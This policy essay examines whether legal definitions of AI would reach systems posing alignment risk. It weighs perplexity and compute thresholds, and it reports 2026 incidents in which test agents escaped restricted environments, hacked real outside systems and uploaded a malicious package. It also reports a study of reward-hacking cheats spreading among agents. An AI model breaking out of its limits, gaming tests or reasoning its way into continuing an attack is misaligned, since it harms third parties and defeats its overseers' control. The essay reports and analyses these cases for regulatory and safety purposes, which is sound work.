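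The order probably does not change what either bill would cover. A statute's own definition normally prevails over an agency's terminology, so an employment office would not bring its document sorter under a ban by calling it "Super Intelligence". The risk of confusion is greater for texts that use the word without defining it. For example, if a city's 2025 purchasing contract forbids suppliers to deliver "superintelligence", a vendor whose federal paperwork describes its spam filter as "Super Intelligence" could face a dispute over whether it has broken the contract. The city presumably meant the older sense, but establishing that would require paying lawyers.

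The new usage could also make real warnings harder to recognise. If a developer reports that it has started testing "a super intelligence system", an official may not know whether the report is routine or urgent enough to raise with the Secretary of Commerce. Such reports need to describe the system's abilities and test results, because readers can no longer tell from the label how powerful the system is.

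### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people "in control of the future" (quoted by Hashim and colleagues). They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure for such limits.

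Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For a passage of four words, two models might score as follows:

Model A: (1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/4)^(−1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4  
Model B: (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2)^(−1/4) = 16^(1/4) = 2

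Model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, and model B's are as uncertain as a choice between two. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score, and models could score below it only with further safeguards.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it gives one number, it needs no human graders, and good prediction draws on a great deal of knowledge. Developers can also usually forecast it before a large training run by extrapolating from smaller runs, which is much harder for an ability such as hacking. A limit based on perplexity would therefore keep some of the predictability of a compute threshold, but would also reflect improvements in data and design that a count of operations does not capture.

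Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

His first objection is persuasive for agents, because predicting the next word of an article does not require a model to use software, recover from a mistake or keep working on a goal for two days. Better tools or more time to reason can make a model far more useful without changing its perplexity on the test passage.

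Perplexity is easy to game partly because models predict tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Suppose a model gives a long word a probability of 1/16. If the word is one token, the model's perplexity on it is 16. If the developer splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model is no better at predicting the word. A developer trying to stay above the floor could therefore choose longer tokens. Regulators could prevent this by measuring prediction per character, but developers could still raise perplexity in other ways. For instance, training a model to answer in the style of an assistant can make it worse at predicting ordinary prose while making it more useful to customers.

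The objection about reinforcement learning is that a limit on prediction would give laboratories more reason to improve their models by rewarding successful work, and those improvements barely show up in perplexity. The limit could then reduce safety, because reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

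### What a developer can know before training

A well-chosen capability definition is more closely tied to the danger than any count of computing operations. A law that defines AI by its ability to hack could cover a small distilled model that breaks into networks and leave out a huge model that only forecasts the weather. Schuett judged capability definitions precise and practicable, which seems right for a simple ability such as handling physical objects. For an ability such as deceiving people or accelerating research, someone has to design a test, and the result depends partly on that design.

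Suppose a rule covers any model that can solve at least half of some population of hacking tasks, and an evaluator tries 100 of them. If a model solves 46, the test doesn't settle whether the rule covers it. The 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 56%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 3 points, and the same percentage score would be fairly good evidence that the model is below the threshold. The larger test costs more, and neither test would correct the underestimate if the evaluator gave the model poor tools.

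Developers also cannot be sure before training whether a model will be able to hack or deceive, though they can work out whether it will pass a compute threshold. Under the Sanders bill, a company that discovered a precursor trait in its finished model would already have developed a banned system and would now possess it. A jury might find the company reckless if an earlier model had shown the trait and the company trained a stronger one anyway, but a start-up with no earlier model would have less warning.

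Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by setting a compute or spending threshold for mandatory testing, then using the model's capability to decide what happens next. The 2025 Senate bill does roughly this. A company would then know before training that the government would require a test, though not whether the model would pass. Distilled models below the threshold could still go untested unless officials had the power to require tests.

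Even a reliable test shows only what a system could do on the day it was tested. A model that cannot break into a network in March may be able to in June, after a customer connects it to better software. The developer has changed nothing, so a rule that bans the ability has to specify whether the developer, the customer or both have broken the law.

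## Which definitions reach the systems that pose alignment risk

An AI system's alignment risk depends only partly on its capabilities. In the incidents of 2026, it also depended on which real systems the AI could reach, whether its developer had finished training and testing it, and sometimes how many copies worked together. A legal definition can help reduce this risk only if it covers systems with these properties and somebody then tests them for the right behaviour.

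### What the 2026 incidents had in common

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, each by one model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

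Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

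The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The models were therefore pursuing that task by means nobody intended. This is less serious than a system having its own goals, but a company whose records are deleted suffers much the same harm in either case.

These incidents required access to real systems, and Anthropic believes none of its four would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used this access against real targets. Access can also make a small departure from instructions public. *OpenAI pauses training of latest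 models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions.

General capability determines what a model can do with its access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work for very long periods and told to post its results only in the company's chat system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models gave up under the same restrictions. But newer models do not always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about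 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Many of the incidents happened inside a developer, before release. All four of Anthropic's occurred in routine pre-release tests, and one involved a research model for internal use. Unreleased models can be riskier than finished products. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, and testers often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

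OpenAI had another such incident on September 20, 2026. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access for frontier training when it resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

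Known incidents may be concentrated before release partly because that is where people looked. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and nobody seems to have published a search on that scale of what customers' agents do. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Oversight may also become harder everywhere, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that the reasoning of frontier models is becoming less visible.

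### Cheating that spreads between agents

Anthropic's incidents show that one agent is enough to cause harm. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

An incident alone cannot show whether agents behave worse because they are in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write code for a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault, accept the failure, or cheat by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

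When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same, so the difference came from what the agents could see.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

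The effect did not appear on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while a single accepted cheat raised the older GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often cheating would start and spread in a real workplace.

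The number of agents and what they can see are difficult for a legal definition to account for, because they are not properties of an AI model and a customer can change both after buying it.

### Eight systems under six definitions

The table applies six definitions to eight hypothetical systems:

- The spreadsheet ratio divides a borrower's debt by their income.
- The credit scorecard is the hand-built regression, and the lender rejects everyone below a cut-off.
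- The CV-ranking tool uses conventional machine learning to score applicants, and a manager signs off on the ranking.
- The staff chat assistant is a general language model that employees can ask about anything.
- The rule-based payment agent pays any invoice that matches a purchase order.
- The language-model payment agent reads invoices and emails, decides which invoices to pay, and pays them without approval.
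- The frontier model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, writes software for its developer and has never left the company.
- The distilled model took 2 × 10^24 operations to train on the frontier model's answers, and the developer sells it for writing software.

All the answers in the table are interpretations. To compare the definitions, the table ignores their limits on industry and field of use. It assumes a large bank uses every system, and it applies New York City's test to lending and payments as if they were hiring decisions. The 10^26 column refers to the model inside a product, and the capability column uses one trait from the Sanders bill, the ability to hack into computers.

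| System | US banks, 2011 | US banks, 2026 | EU AI Act | New York hiring law | 10^26 threshold | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet ratio | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Credit scorecard | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| CV-ranking tool | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
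| Staff chat assistant | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rule-based payment agent | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Language-model payment agent | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Frontier model inside its laboratory | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
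| Distilled model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

The 2026 bank definition covers none of the four systems built on language models. It clearly covers only the CV-ranking tool, which cannot take actions. Restoring the 2011 wording would help little, because it requires a quantitative estimate, and a payment or a piece of software is not one. The British and Canadian definitions include other kinds of output and would probably cover all four systems if a bank relied on them.

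The EU's definition covers the language-model systems best, but its coverage of the most powerful one is uncertain. The frontier model clearly "infers," but the Act may not apply to models that stay inside a company. A developer could therefore have duties for the distilled copy it sells and perhaps none for the stronger original it keeps.

It is unclear whether New York's law covers the CV-ranking tool, even though legislators wrote it for that kind of product, because coverage depends on how much weight the manager gives the score. The law would cover the language-model payment agent if it were not limited to hiring, because the agent decides alone. A test of human involvement therefore captures freedom to act without approval, which is one property that matters for alignment risk. But it misses the frontier model, which may write software for thirty hours without issuing anything like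 a score or a decision about a person.

The 10^26 threshold and the capability definition give the same result for the frontier model but may differ on the distilled one. The capability column stays "unclear" for the distilled model until someone tests how much hacking ability survives distillation. For the chat assistant and the language-model payment agent, both columns depend on which model the bank bought. Even if that model is covered, the duties under the American state laws would fall on its developer, not the bank.

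The definitions classify the rule-based payment agent the same way as the spreadsheet ratio. This leaves a serious gap for a bank's finances, as the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start transactions suggests, but it is about right for alignment risk. The agent has learned no aims and cannot look for a way around its limit. If it pays every invoice twice, a programmer made a mistake, and ordinary payment controls are the appropriate remedy.

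### Whether the checks would have found anything

A legal definition can cover a system without anyone having to test it for misaligned behaviour. The language-model payment agent counts as an AI system under EU law, but paying a company's invoices is not a high-risk use, so the bank would have few duties beyond supporting its staff's AI literacy.

Bank-style validation is much more demanding. If a bank's validators had applied the methods in the 2011 guidance to Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic's tests, they would have read about its design and training data to assess its conceptual soundness. Anthropic knows far more about both, and even after the incidents it could not find a single root cause in the model's training for the biased reasoning.

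Outcomes analysis would not have helped much either, because it checks the accuracy of predictions, and a break-in is not a prediction error. In Vaid's experiments, it could have misled validators. The forbidden code passed the faulty test and the correct code failed it, so validators who scored agents by the number of tests passed would have rated the agents that cheated more highly.

Validators would probably have been more useful checking the conditions in which the model ran. An independent reviewer might have noticed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, or asked OpenAI for proof that its agent could not reach the internet. Fixing those faults would have prevented the harm, but it would not have revealed what the models do once they have access, which matters because customers often give agents access on purpose.

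To find the behaviour itself, a tester has to choose the right situation. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That is one run in 23,500. At that rate, a validator who ran 100 ordinary tests would have only about a 0.4% chance of seeing the behaviour even once:

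1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^100 ≈ 0.004

In Anthropic's recreation of the test, Mythos 5 misbehaved about 80% of the time, so two runs would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of showing the misbehavior at least once. The first rate is rough, since the search missed some transcripts and many of the runs may have offered no opportunity for a break-in, but no plausible correction would make the two rates equal. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope, and its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added such a test. A bank validator with less time and no access to the training process would probably not have thought of this test first.

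Vaid's results suggest that if a model inventory lists one agent and a validator tests it alone, the validator might record a cheating rate of 7% for a system whose rate in a team could reach 94%. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents. A bank could do this only if its inventory recorded which agents work together, and a definition that treats each agent as a separate model gives the bank little reason to record that.

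Even a careful bias audit would not have detected the behaviour in any of these incidents. A model with a perfect impact ratio of 1 can still break into a company's computers. If the audit applied to the language-model payment agent, an auditor might compare how often it paid suppliers owned by men and by women. That could reveal unfairness, but it would not show whether the agent splits an invoice into two payments to stay under a spending limit. Likewise, Anthropic's tests would not show whether a CV-ranking tool favours men.

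The laws with compute thresholds come closer to addressing alignment risk, since California's also covers risks from internal use. But that law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which almost certainly train models above the threshold, both had serious incidents later that year. The law mainly requires planning and disclosure, so developers choose their own tests, and these two companies had not thought of the tests they needed.

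OpenAI applies a capability definition to itself. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans. The framework therefore covers models that never leave the laboratory, an advantage over the EU's approach. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level for hacking. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

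By then, six weeks had passed since OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that OpenAI had not rated Critical had already broken into a real company. A capability threshold can therefore be set correctly for misuse by skilled criminals and still take effect too late for alignment risk. Lowering the threshold would cover more models, but more of the testing would be wasted on models that behave well.

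### The case for regulating conduct

Arguably, the definition of a system hardly matters here, and the law should regulate what developers do. The responses to the incidents support this view. OpenAI cut frontier training off from the internet. Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. AISI tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. None of them estimated anything or had to decide whether a model was an "AI system".

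OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The rule would apply at the point where the September incident began, long before there was a product to classify. It would also give reviewers a written list of assumptions to check, including the one about internet access that proved false. OpenAI has an interest in rules that resemble its own practice. An assumption in its own safety case had also failed eight days before it published the proposal, although writing assumptions down makes them easier to correct.

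A conduct rule still needs a scope definition, because somebody has to decide which training runs count as "frontier". OpenAI keeps two documents partly for this reason. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations and depends on the compute thresholds in the law. That document explains that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can revise the Preparedness Framework as it learns, but regulators can't enforce a definition that the company is free to change.

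If the rule covers only the largest developers, however, a rough definition may be good enough. A company that spends billions on training clearly falls under the rule, whether the law counts its computing operations or its research budget. It also has little to gain from relabelling one model if its duties extend to everything it trains. The advocates of conduct rules therefore have the better argument for frontier models inside these companies' laboratories.

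Their argument is weaker for harm that begins elsewhere. A law addressed to "developers" might miss both AISI, a government body that tests other organisations' models, and the outside partner that built all the tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* would go further and require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. That would cover the bank with a language-model payment agent, but also many thousands of other firms, each of which would need to know whether its software counts as AI. The old disputes over whether rule engines and spreadsheets count could then resume.

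Vaid's experiments suggest that both kinds of rule are needed. The large differences between models may partly reflect how developers trained them, which a conduct rule could influence. But the agents were released models with fixed weights, and the cheating spread because of what they could see in a shared record. If a bank connects 256 agents and lets each one read its neighbours' work, the developer may never know, so any duty to test that network has to fall on the bank. The definition must then be broad enough to cover agents that the bank did not build and that may each look harmless alone.
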